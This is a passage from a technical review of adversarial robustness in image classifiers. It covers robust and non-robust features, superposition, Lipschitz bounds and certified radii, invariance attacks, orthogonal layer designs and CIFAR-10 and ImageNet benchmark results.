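Bugs make up most successful attacks at the smallest perturbation size and almost none at the largest. SAM removes many bugs but leaves the features as fragile as before. Crawford and colleagues estimated the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changes the features enough to alter the prediction. It averaged 0.38 with both ordinary training and SAM, compared with 1.61 with adversarial training.

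This is the best evidence that both views are partly right. Some of the sensitivity of ordinary networks does not come from useful features, and a training method can reduce it without affecting the rest. But the measured shares of bugs and useful features depend on the attack. Crawford and colleagues used one that follows the slope of the loss, which tends to lead towards useful features. Nakkiran's search found bugs for 98.6% of images at 8/255, whereas the table shows almost none at that size. The measure also relies on transfer between networks to identify useful features, but networks could share a weakness for other reasons.

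Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiments with altered training sets. Training on shifted labels gave 33.4% accuracy on ordinary images, somewhat below the original figure. Under a strong attack of size 8/255, a network trained on the robust version of the data got only 2.0% right, against 61.6% with adversarial training. Li and colleagues had found a similar weakness and inferred that robust features alone cannot make a network robust. But Crawford and colleagues found that most of the successful attacks on their network at that size worked through useful features. The network had apparently learned non-robust features again, from images meant to contain only robust ones.

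Small, non-robust features may often be parts of larger, robust ones. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that a network may respond to a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which predict the class but are easier to alter than the whole animal. To test this, they trained a network on randomly relabelled adversarial examples, so that only non-robust features were useful to it, then tested it on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. It should have scored 10% if the two kinds of feature were unrelated, but it scored 23.4%. When the labels were shifted by a fixed amount instead of at random, which should push the score below 10%, it scored 14.3%. The effect is modest, but it matters for Lipschitz bounds because a network that can no longer react strongly to the whiskers may still be able to recognise the cat.

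### How small are the useful patterns in real images?

Nakkiran pointed out a weakness in Ilyas and colleagues' definition. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust function that agrees with it on all the data but changes sharply between data points. So a function's steepness doesn't prove that the pattern it detects is small. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) avoid this problem by looking for small patterns in the images themselves.

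Prach and Lampert used the principal components of CIFAR-10, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. There are 3,072 components, the same as the number of colour values in each image. They kept some of the components, discarded the rest, and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what remained. For the 1-Lipschitz network, they measured CRA at the benchmark radius of 36/255.

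| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network: clean accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network: CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

When they kept only components 513 to 3072, which hold about 2% of the variance, an ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly. The 1-Lipschitz network reached a CRA of only 9% even on its training images, no better than guessing. With only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, an ordinary network still got 39% right.

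Those last components are the clearest real example of the feature of size ±δ. The colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of the brightness range. At that scale, a typical image is only about 0.2 from the average in these 1,024 directions, and two images are about 0.27 apart. A perturbation at the benchmark radius of 0.141 can cover half that distance, so no classifier that uses only these directions can be robust to such perturbations for most images. Yet these directions carry enough information for a classifier to do nearly four times as well as guessing.

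The case is weaker for the larger set of components. The same estimate gives a typical extent of about 2 across components 513 to 3072, which is many times the benchmark radius. The data vary very little along each direction, but small differences add up over 2,560 of them. The low CRA shows that this network failed to use these components robustly, but it does not prove that every network would fail.

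The last row of the table comes closest to the situation that the feature view describes. The 16 largest components vary a great deal but generalise poorly, and the small ones generalise well but are hard to use robustly. An ordinary network reaches 86% accuracy with both sets, while the 1-Lipschitz network's CRA is 35%, barely above the 31% it reaches with the large components alone. Accuracy and CRA aren't strictly comparable, since CRA also requires a margin. Prach and Lampert prove separately that data with this structure can make a robust classifier far harder to learn than an accurate one.

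The second row limits what one can conclude, because an ordinary network loses only three points of accuracy without the small components. The small components alone are enough for 85% accuracy, but most of their information about the class is also in the first 512 components. Even with only those 512, a gap of 30 points remains between the ordinary network's accuracy and the other network's CRA. If small features explain that gap, they must also be present among the larger components, perhaps as weak combinations of them.

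### Superposition as another cause

The first two views concern the relation between the input and the scores, while a third attributes sensitivity to how networks store information internally. A network often has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, and it can do so by giving them directions that are not perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. This causes interference, meaning that activating one concept slightly activates others. In this literature, a "feature" is one of these internal directions, whereas Ilyas and colleagues use the word for any function of the input.

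Interference between features directly affects the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, each as a direction of length 1, and reads each feature by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction. If W is the matrix whose columns are the 100 directions and x lists the feature values, the readouts are WᵀWx. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are all 1, so its stretching factors (eigenvalues) add up to 100. At most 20 of them can be above zero, because everything passes through 20 dimensions. The largest, which is the Lipschitz constant of the readout, is therefore at least 100/20 = 5. With 100 dimensions, all the factors could be 1. Packing the features into fewer dimensions therefore makes the readout more sensitive, even though none of the features is small.

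Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, experimented with toy networks of this size, which compress 100 inputs into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. Networks use more superposition when most inputs are zero most of the time, since interference then seldom matters. Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition by changing how often the inputs were zero. Vulnerability to attack generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the network stored features as opposite pairs. Conversely, making the networks more robust through adversarial training reduced superposition, and average interference was about twice as high in an ordinary toy network as in a robust one.

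Their evidence from a real network is less direct, because they couldn't control superposition in it. They took versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training and fitted sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a network's activations as a combination of a few features. The descriptions were more accurate for the more robust versions, which suggests less superposition. Attacks also raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. But robust networks might be easier to describe because they have stopped using many small features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, and the measurements don't distinguish between the two explanations.

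In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a task that rules out non-robust features. Each input number counted as evidence for one class, and the correct class was the one with the most total evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct class after every perturbation and count an attack as successful only if that class had not changed. The network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes.

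For this network they could calculate the best attack from class j to class k. It is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. A standard attack found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. When Stevinson and colleagues made the layer as wide as the number of classes, interference disappeared, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size they tried.

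Gorton and Lewis could also control how often adversarial examples transferred between networks by changing how correlated the inputs were. With unrelated inputs, each network arranged its features differently, and 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. With strongly correlated inputs, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred. Shared vulnerability is therefore weaker evidence for non-robust features than it seemed in 2019, and the same caution applies to Crawford and colleagues' measure. The experiment with shifted labels is harder to explain by superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations carry interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this.

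In experiments on real images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer. They used the directions of the classes in that layer to predict which other classes an attack would strengthen or weaken. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. Ordinary networks usually have more than enough dimensions for ten classes just before the output, so interference between classes there probably explains little of their vulnerability. There could be more interference in earlier layers, where it is harder to measure. Weight decay, a standard method for keeping weights small, can also increase interference. Strong weight decay had an effect similar to that of a narrow layer because it reduced the number of dimensions the network used.

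Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, and the toy experiments support that. If superposition also matters in large networks, a cap on the Lipschitz constant would act on a real cause, but it would also restrict what the network can do. With no stretching factor above 1, the network in the example would have to read its 100 features more faintly from the 20 dimensions they share, or store fewer of them.

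### What do 1-Lipschitz networks learn?

If sensitivity is a symptom of the features a network learns, a constrained network should learn different features. The most suggestive evidence comes from the constrained network's gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to the pixels shows which small changes would affect the score most, and a picture of the gradient's absolute values is called a saliency map. For ordinary networks, these maps tend to look like noise.

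*On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) studies 1-Lipschitz networks trained with a two-part loss. For two classes, the network outputs a single number f(x), whose sign gives the prediction. One part of the loss pushes the two classes' average values of f as far apart as the Lipschitz constraint allows. The other penalises images whose margin is below a target. Minimising this loss is equivalent to solving an optimal transport problem, which means finding the most efficient way to move all the images of one class onto those of the other.

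Serrurier and colleagues prove that, for a network that minimises the loss exactly, the gradient at an image points along the line to its partner in the other class. If the classes are far enough apart, the gradient also points to the nearest adversarial example, which lies exactly |f(x)| away. An image with a score of 0.5 then has a certified radius of 0.5 and an adversarial example at that distance, so no larger radius could be certified. Attacking such a network also changes the image in a meaningful way. When they followed the gradient from a handwritten 0, it turned into a recognisable 5. On ImageNet, the saliency maps were less noisy than an ordinary network's and agreed better with the parts of the image that people consider important.

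These results don't establish that capping the Lipschitz constant changed the features. The theorem describes a perfect solution, which a trained network only approximates. Serrurier and colleagues changed both the loss and the constraint, so either could have made the maps clearer. Gradients can also become clearer without a cap. In their model with two clouds of points, Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training can bring the gradient closer to the line joining the two classes.

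Prach and Lampert kept the constraint and changed only the loss. A 1-Lipschitz network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and zero certified robust accuracy (CRA) with one version of the loss, and 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% CRA with another. The first version rescales the network's scores before computing the loss, so a tiny margin is as good as a large one, and the network can rely on small features despite the constraint. The constraint limits only the margin that a small feature can provide. It discourages the network from using that feature if the loss also favors a larger margin.

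An experiment with principal components shows the effect of training for margin. A 1-Lipschitz network trained this way on the first 512 components had a certified robust accuracy of 61%, and adding the other 2,560 raised it by only one point. An ordinary network could classify 85% of the images correctly from those 2,560 components alone.

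## Is a small Lipschitz constant necessary or sufficient for robustness?

Researchers commonly expect networks with smaller Lipschitz constants to be more robust, and *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) repeats this expectation. It combines four claims, since the constant can be global or local, and a small one could be sufficient or necessary for robustness. All four are false without qualification. A small constant, global or local, is sufficient only if the margins are large relative to it. A robust classifier doesn't need a small constant either, since its scores can be steep where that doesn't make it less robust. But for every robust classifier there is a smooth one that gives the same answers near the data, so smoothness is necessary in that weaker sense.

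### Dividing the scores by the constant

Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant reduces the constant to 1 without making the network any more robust. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that if the score function g has constant L, then f = g/L has constant 1. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the largest score stays the largest at every input. The new network therefore has the same predictions, accuracy and adversarial examples as the old one. Its certificates don't change either, because every margin shrinks by the same factor as the constant. For the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues plotted, the division would reduce the margin from 10.2 to about 0.10 at most, and the decision boundary would still be about 0.07 away.

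A constant of 1 therefore rules out very little. Béthune and colleagues gave the images in CIFAR-100 random labels and trained a 1-Lipschitz network until it got 99.96% of them right. Since random labels often differ between similar images, the network needed a very irregular boundary. The constraint allowed such a boundary because the margins could be small.

The scale of the scores does matter during training, because the usual loss keeps falling as margins grow, even for images the network already classifies correctly. Béthune and colleagues show that multiplying the scores by a factor τ, which they call the temperature, inside the loss has the same effect as raising the cap on the Lipschitz constant from 1 to τ. Two "1-Lipschitz" networks can therefore have been trained quite differently. *LiST* (2026) proposes a training method that makes the effect of τ on the constant explicit.

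A large margin by itself is no more informative. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have a large margin and a low loss at a point where its local constant is arbitrarily large. Rescaling the scores is enough to produce such a case. Let the input be a single number x and the two scores be kx and 0. At x = 1, the margin and the local constant are both k. As k grows, the loss falls towards zero and the local constant grows without limit, but the decision boundary stays at x = 0, one unit away. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that confident predictions are fragile.

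### Steep slopes in harmless places

A small global Lipschitz constant is not necessary for robustness, because a robust classifier can have the flat regions and sharp transitions that Hein and Andriushchenko described. Suppose each input x is a single number, with one class at −1 and below and the other at 1 and above. Let the gap between the two class scores be 1,000x, with the gap itself limited to values between −1 and 1. The gap is then −1 up to x = −0.001, rises through zero, and is 1 from x = 0.001 onwards.

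The prediction at x = 1 does not change under any perturbation smaller than 1, and no classifier could tolerate larger perturbations for both classes. But the gap has a global Lipschitz constant of 1,000, which certifies a radius of only 1/1,000. The local constant is zero within 0.99 of x = 1, so it certifies a radius of 0.99.

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, call a large global constant "uninformative regarding adversarial examples". They instead use the typical slope, which is the root mean square of the slope over the inputs. Their example is the function ½xᵀBx, where B is a symmetric matrix and the d coordinates of x are independent standard normal numbers. If the function varies in only one direction, the steepest slope among inputs up to the typical length is √d times the typical slope, or about 55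 times for inputs with as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image. However, the typical slope can be small even when a minority of inputs are easy to attack.

A small local constant is not necessary either. Suppose the gap near an image is 2 + 0.5 sin(1000t), where t is the distance moved in some direction. The slope reaches 500, so the local constant guarantees robustness only within a radius of 2/500, or 0.004. But the gap never falls below 1.5, so the prediction never changes. Proofs that random networks have adversarial examples usually show that the gradient at the input is large, which implies a large Lipschitz constant. But a large constant doesn't by itself imply that adversarial examples exist, because a steep slope has to continue far enough to bring the gap to zero.

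### A smooth version of every robust classifier

Many different score functions can produce the same predictions. If a classifier is robust on a set of inputs, at least one smooth score function reproduces its behaviour there.

Suppose a classifier keeps its prediction at each input in some set under every change of size up to r. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that any two of these inputs with different predictions are more than 2r apart. Otherwise the balls of radius r around them would share a point, which would need both predictions.

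Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, supply the smooth scores. Group the inputs by predicted class, and give each class i the score

Fᵢ(x) = −(distance from x to the nearest input in group i) / r.

(Yang and colleagues omit the minus sign and pick the smallest score, which gives the same classifier.) Moving x changes its distance to a group by at most the length of the move, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r everywhere. At an input in group y, the score of y is 0 and every other score is below −2. After a move shorter than r, the score of y is still above −1 and the others are still below −1, so the smooth classifier gives the same answer as the original one throughout each ball of radius r. The constants also certify the full radius r, because the gap between the score of y and any other score starts above 2 and changes by at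 most 2/r per unit of distance.

In the one-dimensional example, r is 1 and the gap between the smooth scores is 2x in the region between the classes. The gap's slope never exceeds 2, so the certified radius at x = 1 is 2/2 = 1, a thousand times the radius that the steep function's global constant certified.

Leino and colleagues prove a related theorem for a finite set of inputs. If local constants certify every input in the set at radius ε, then some other classifier makes the same predictions on the set and certifies all of it with a single global constant. For two classes, they divide space into cells, each containing the points closer to one input than to any other. The new classifier's score is the distance to the nearest wall between cells of different classes, positive in one class's cells and negative in the other's. This function is equally steep everywhere, so its local constants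 equal its global one.

In principle, then, capping the global constant need not make a classifier less robust. But the theorem does not cover images outside the set. A score based on distances to known inputs may do badly on new images, because it works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar known one. Leino and colleagues also warn that training may not find the smooth network and that the bound computed for its constant may be too loose to certify anything.

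They tested the idea by adding an extra output to a network that scores highest whenever the global bound is too large to certify the prediction. Since the extra output is never the correct answer, ordinary training penalises the network for every image it cannot certify. On CIFAR-10, at the benchmark radius of 36/255, the network reached a certified robust accuracy of 58.4% using only the global bound, against 51.3% for an earlier method that used local bounds. The global constant lay between 11.0 and 15.8, while the steepest slopes they could find near test images averaged 3.7, compared with 96.2 for an ordinary network. In the ideal construction, the global constant would equal the steepest slope near test images, but the real network was still steeper in some places than it was near typical images.

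### Similar constants, different robustness

The theorems allow two networks with the same constant to differ greatly in robustness. Yang and colleagues measured trained networks in 2020 and found such a pair. For each test image, they searched for a nearby image that maximised the ratio

(sum of the absolute changes in the scores) / (largest change in any colour value),

and they averaged this ratio over the test set. This is their empirical local constant. The search took ten steps and stayed within 0.031 of the original image in every colour value, or about 8/255.

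They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), again using ten steps. Each step moves the image in a direction that increases the loss while keeping the perturbation within the limit. The table also shows results for Restricted ImageNet, which contains only some of ImageNet's classes, with a limit of 0.005. Gradient regularisation penalises steep slopes during training. TRADES penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on an attacked copy, and β is the weight of that penalty.

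| Training | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack | CIFAR-10: local constant | Restricted ImageNet: accuracy under attack | Restricted ImageNet: local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.7 | 7.9% | 32,228.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 | 62.1% | 886.8 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 | 79.9% | 2,144.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 | 82.3% | 288.0 |
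| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 | 82.1% | 200.9 |

As Yang and colleagues observe, networks with smaller local Lipschitz constants were mostly more robust, and the ordinary network had by far the largest constant and was the most fragile. But on CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 gave nearly the same constant, and the TRADES network was correct about twice as often under attack. Their clean accuracy differed by about four points, which is too little to explain this. On Restricted ImageNet, gradient regularisation gave a constant less than half that of TRADES, but its network was about 18 points less accurate under attack.

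The way Yang and colleagues measured the constant could explain such results, mainly because they did not divide it by the margin, the gap between an image's top two scores. A constant of 28 allows the scores to change by a total of about 28 × 0.031, or 0.87, within the perturbation limit. An image with a margin of 2 can withstand that, but an image with a margin of 0.1 may not. If TRADES produces larger margins than gradient regularisation does, it would give more robustness at the same constant. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Yang and colleagues did not report the margins.

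The average also doesn't show how the slopes are distributed. An average of 28 could mean that every image has a slope of 28, or that a tenth of the images have a slope of 280 and the rest have a slope of zero. The sum of score changes includes changes that cannot affect the prediction, such as all the scores rising by the same amount. Because a gradient search can miss the steepest point, the true constants may be higher than the measured ones.

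The attack is weak by current standards, so the accuracies are upper estimates. But a stronger attack would probably not remove the difference. To do so, it would have to lower the accuracy of the TRADES network by more than 20 points while barely affecting the network trained with gradient regularisation. Yang and colleagues also reached similar conclusions with a second attack that tries many wrong classes in turn.

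### Stability and correctness

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found networks that became more robust as their local Lipschitz constants grew. They separated robust accuracy into two conditions, correctness and stability. Their "perturbation stability" is the share of images on which the network keeps its prediction under every allowed perturbation, whether or not the prediction is right.

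They trained networks of different widths (numbers of units per layer) on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The last column shows the share of images on which the network was stable but wrong, calculated as stability minus robust accuracy.

| Width | Weight of the TRADES penalty | Clean accuracy | Stability | Accuracy under attack | Stable but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
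| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 21.5% |
| 1 | 21 | 69.0% | 75.2% | 46.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 13.1% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 15.6% |

With the penalty weight at 6, the wider network was slightly less stable than the narrow one but about six percentage points more accurate under attack, because more of its stable predictions were right. Its local Lipschitz constant was larger throughout training, although Wu and colleagues measured the slope of the loss rather than of the scores. A heavier penalty made the narrow network more stable but slightly less accurate under attack, and nearly 29% of its test predictions were then wrong but unchanged by the attack. On the wide network, a heavier penalty raised both stability and accuracy under attack.

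To explain why wider networks are steeper, Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, the slope of the loss is at most of the order of √(mH), where m is the width and H the number of layers. This upper bound allows slopes to grow with width but does not show that they must. Their measurements are better evidence that they do. They also ran AutoAttack to check that weak attacks had not inflated their results. With a penalty weight adjusted to the width, the widest network in their table got 54.7% right under AutoAttack, compared with 56.5% under PGD.

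Recent tests have also given mixed results. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares two fully connected networks, one trained conventionally and one for robustness, both with at least 98% test accuracy. Unlike Yang and colleagues' estimates, its local constants are proven upper bounds, calculated for the same radius as each attack. Higher bounds went with higher failure rates. Matching accuracy and radii makes this a cleaner test, but it involves only two networks, and the difference in training could have changed their margins as well as their Lipschitz constants.

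*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) tests classifiers that compare an image with learned representatives of each class. A Lipschitz constraint led to robustness only when the experimenters jointly chose the target constant, the weight of the penalty that enforces it, and the width of the neighbourhood. On Imagenette-160, a small collection of photographs, a constrained model withstood PGD best over the range of perturbations where accuracy remained substantial. But some unconstrained models performed about as well as their constrained counterparts. One unconstrained baseline also scored 0.36 in one run on this collection and 0.46 in another, although none of the three settings applied to it. With that much variation between runs, small differences between models are weak evidence that one is more robust.

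### Changes outside the certified ball

Even a network with large margins and a small Lipschitz constant has a guarantee only for changes that are small in the distance that defines the constant, and that distance may be a poor measure of how much an image has changed. Brightening every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by a single step, which nobody would notice, exceeds the benchmark radius, so a certificate at that radius does not cover it. The network may well handle the change correctly, but this is not guaranteed. The same is true of a small rotation or a one-pixel shift, which can alter many pixels at once.

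A larger radius would not solve the problem, because changes of the same size can differ in meaning. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which was a Euclidean change of size 19. They then added random noise of the same size to the original photograph, and the noise was imperceptible. A classifier should change its prediction for the pineapple but not for the noise. If it keeps predicting goldfinch under every change of size 19, it will mislabel the pineapple. If its guaranteed radius is smaller than 19, the noise could change its prediction without violating the guarantee.

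A different distance may suit the task better. For text, Brau and colleagues describe a certificate that counts edits to the input instead of measuring Euclidean distance. But no simple distance will match human judgement completely. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that puts every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class is as hard as the classification task. Anyone with such a distance could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

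### When the true class changes

The assumption that an allowed perturbation never changes the true class can fail. If a small change turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that still outputs "3" is wrong because its prediction stayed the same. Researchers call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example. A Lipschitz bound does not protect against these examples, because it limits how fast the scores can change but does not require them to change.

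Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that ordinary networks are too invariant to some changes as well as too sensitive to others. For almost any image in MNIST (handwritten digits) or ImageNet, they could alter the content that determines the class without changing the network's hidden activations. They attributed this partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which does not push a network to use everything in an image that bears on the image's class.

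In a linear network, the two weaknesses depend on different properties of the weight matrix. The largest stretching factor determines how sensitive the output can be, while the smallest stretching factor and the directions mapped to zero determine which input changes have little or no effect on it. Capping the Lipschitz constant limits only the largest factor. Some invariance is unavoidable, because a classifier that reduces 3,072 colour values to ten scores has at least 3,062 independent directions at each image in which a very small step leaves the scores almost unchanged. This invariance is harmful only if the true class changes along those directions.

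Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, constructed a simple case with both weaknesses. Each input has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. To tell which sphere an input is on, the classifier computes the input's length from only 490 of the coordinates and compares it with a threshold. Its accuracy on test data is nearly 100%, and its score has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

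An attacker can slide a point along the outer sphere until enough of its length lies in the ten missing coordinates. The classifier then assigns it to the inner sphere, although the true class has not changed. An attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere whose missing coordinates are zero and add 0.83 to one of them. The true length becomes √(1² + 0.83²), or about 1.3, which puts the point on the outer sphere without changing the classifier's score.

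Tramèr and colleagues looked for such examples among handwritten digits. For each digit, they searched the training data for the most similar image of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then altered the original to look more like that image, within a fixed limit. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attempt counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 40% of the brightness range, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of images and hand editing succeeded on 88%.

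They then tested a network with 87% certified accuracy for changes of up to 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits but agreed with people on only 63%. On the digits edited by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The certificate was mathematically correct, since the predictions stayed the same. But people saw many of the altered images as different digits, so 87% was not the network's true robust accuracy at that size of change.

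Other robust networks also did worse on these examples than an undefended one. Among the successful automatic attacks at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, and a network with adversarial training at 0.3 agreed on none. That group had only about 21 images, so the percentages are imprecise, but the ordering was the same at 0.4 and when the attack could change a few pixels by any amount. Agreement with people also fell steadily as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks to withstand larger perturbations. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved agreement, though not to the level of the undefended network.

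Such a network can still score well on ordinary test data because some features are too robust. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even when every pixel can change by 0.4. For digits in general, it should be of very little use for identifying the class. A network that relies on it can satisfy a demanding certificate on the test set and still miss the strokes that turn one digit into another. These overly robust features are the counterpart of Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features.

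How far this affects Lipschitz-constrained networks depends on the radius. If the nearest image of another true class is at distance d, a network with a certified radius larger than d must misclassify some image within that radius. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 32/255 in each colour value can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. Such a change can have a Euclidean size of about 7, roughly 50 times the benchmark radius of 36/255, so certificates at that radius are unlikely to cover many changes of true class. But a network can be too invariant well beyond the radius used in training. When Tramèr and colleagues trained digit classifiers to withstand changes of 0.2, the classifiers were more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance attacks of size 0.3 and above.

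## How much accuracy do Lipschitz-constrained networks give up?

On CIFAR-10, the best 1-Lipschitz network classifies 92.7% of clean images correctly and certifies 81.7% at the benchmark radius of 36/255. An ordinary network gets about 95% right but has no useful certificate. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the best 1-Lipschitz results are 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy, while ordinary networks passed 80% clean accuracy years ago. These shortfalls have several causes, some of which depend more on how researchers build and train the networks than on the Lipschitz bound itself.

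### Building layers that preserve length

Most current designs use weight matrices that are orthogonal (square with orthonormal columns) or close to it. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect a vector but never changes its length, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1.

A certificate only requires the largest stretching factor to be at most 1. But *LipSSD* (2026) points out that factors below 1 weaken the gradients used in training. If each of 32 layers shrinks some direction to 90% of its length, only about 3% of the original length remains after the last layer. If the difference between a cat and a dog lies in that direction, it shrinks by the same amount, and the margin shrinks with it.

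An ordinary training step would destroy the orthogonality, so the designs need a way to keep it. The BRO layer from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* lets training adjust an unconstrained matrix V and computes the layer's weights from it:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the directions of V's columns and keeps the rest, so the length stays the same.

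For example, if V is the single column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5 and W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). W maps the vector (3, 4) to (−1.4, −4.8), and both vectors have length 5. Any other nonzero column would also give an orthogonal W. V must have fewer columns than rows, because any invertible square V would give W = −I, leaving nothing to learn.

For convolutional layers, Lai and colleagues first use a Fourier transform to split the image into spatial frequencies. A convolution that wraps around at the edges then becomes a separate small matrix multiplication at each frequency, and they apply the formula to each of these matrices.

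The activation functions between the layers should preserve length too. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it turns (−4, 3) into (0, 3), reducing the length from 5 to 3. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts the values in pairs. It turns (−4, 3) into (3, −4), so the length stays 5. The choice of activation function also affects which functions a network can represent.

LipNeXt, the design by Hu and colleagues, starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it at each training step by a second orthogonal matrix close to the identity. The product stays orthogonal, so LipNeXt doesn't need a formula such as BRO's. To save time, it approximates this second matrix with a few terms of a series, and after every pass through the data it resets each trained matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

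LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with pixel shifts. A small filter on a single channel can preserve all lengths only if it shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign, without blending pixels. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix channels. Without the shifts, its certified robust accuracy (CRA) on CIFAR-10 drops from 73.2% to 53.6%. These simplifications make large models practical. On the same hardware, a pass through ImageNet takes 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, a network of BRO layers, with 86 million.

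### A loss that rewards margin

A network built this way can still have tiny margins, so the loss has to favour larger ones. Cross-entropy converts the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. Brau and colleagues describe a common version with two adjustments. Like Lipschitz-margin training, it requires the correct class to outscore the others by a set offset, typically √2 · L · ε for a target radius ε. It also divides all scores by a temperature t before computing the probabilities.

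The temperature t determines how large the margin must be before the loss is close to zero. Suppose there are two classes, no offset, and a margin of 0.2, which is just enough for the benchmark radius when L is 1. With t = 1, the correct class gets a probability of only 0.55, so training keeps pushing for a larger margin. With t = 0.05, the probability is 0.98, and a larger margin would barely reduce the loss.

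BRONet's loss adds a factor of (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability of the correct class after these adjustments. This factor is 1/32 at p = 0.5 and 1/100,000 at p = 0.9, so images with comfortable margins have almost no influence on training. The idea is that a constrained network can't give every image a large margin, so training should focus on the images where it helps. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss and 0.258 with plain cross-entropy.

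### The record from 2021 to 2026

The table covers the main designs. Cayley, AOL and SLL are types of layer, while LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt are whole networks. The generated data are extra training images from a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into pictures. The figures are percentages from Hu and colleagues, Lai and colleagues, and *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), which introduced the improved LiResNet.

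| Design | Generated data | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: CRA at 36/255 | CIFAR-10: CRA at 108/255 | ImageNet: clean accuracy | ImageNet: CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | No | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 | – | – |
| AOL (2022) | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 | – | – |
| SLL (2023) | No | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 | – | – |
| Improved LiResNet (2023) | No | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 | 47.3 | 35.3 |
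| BRONet (2025) | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
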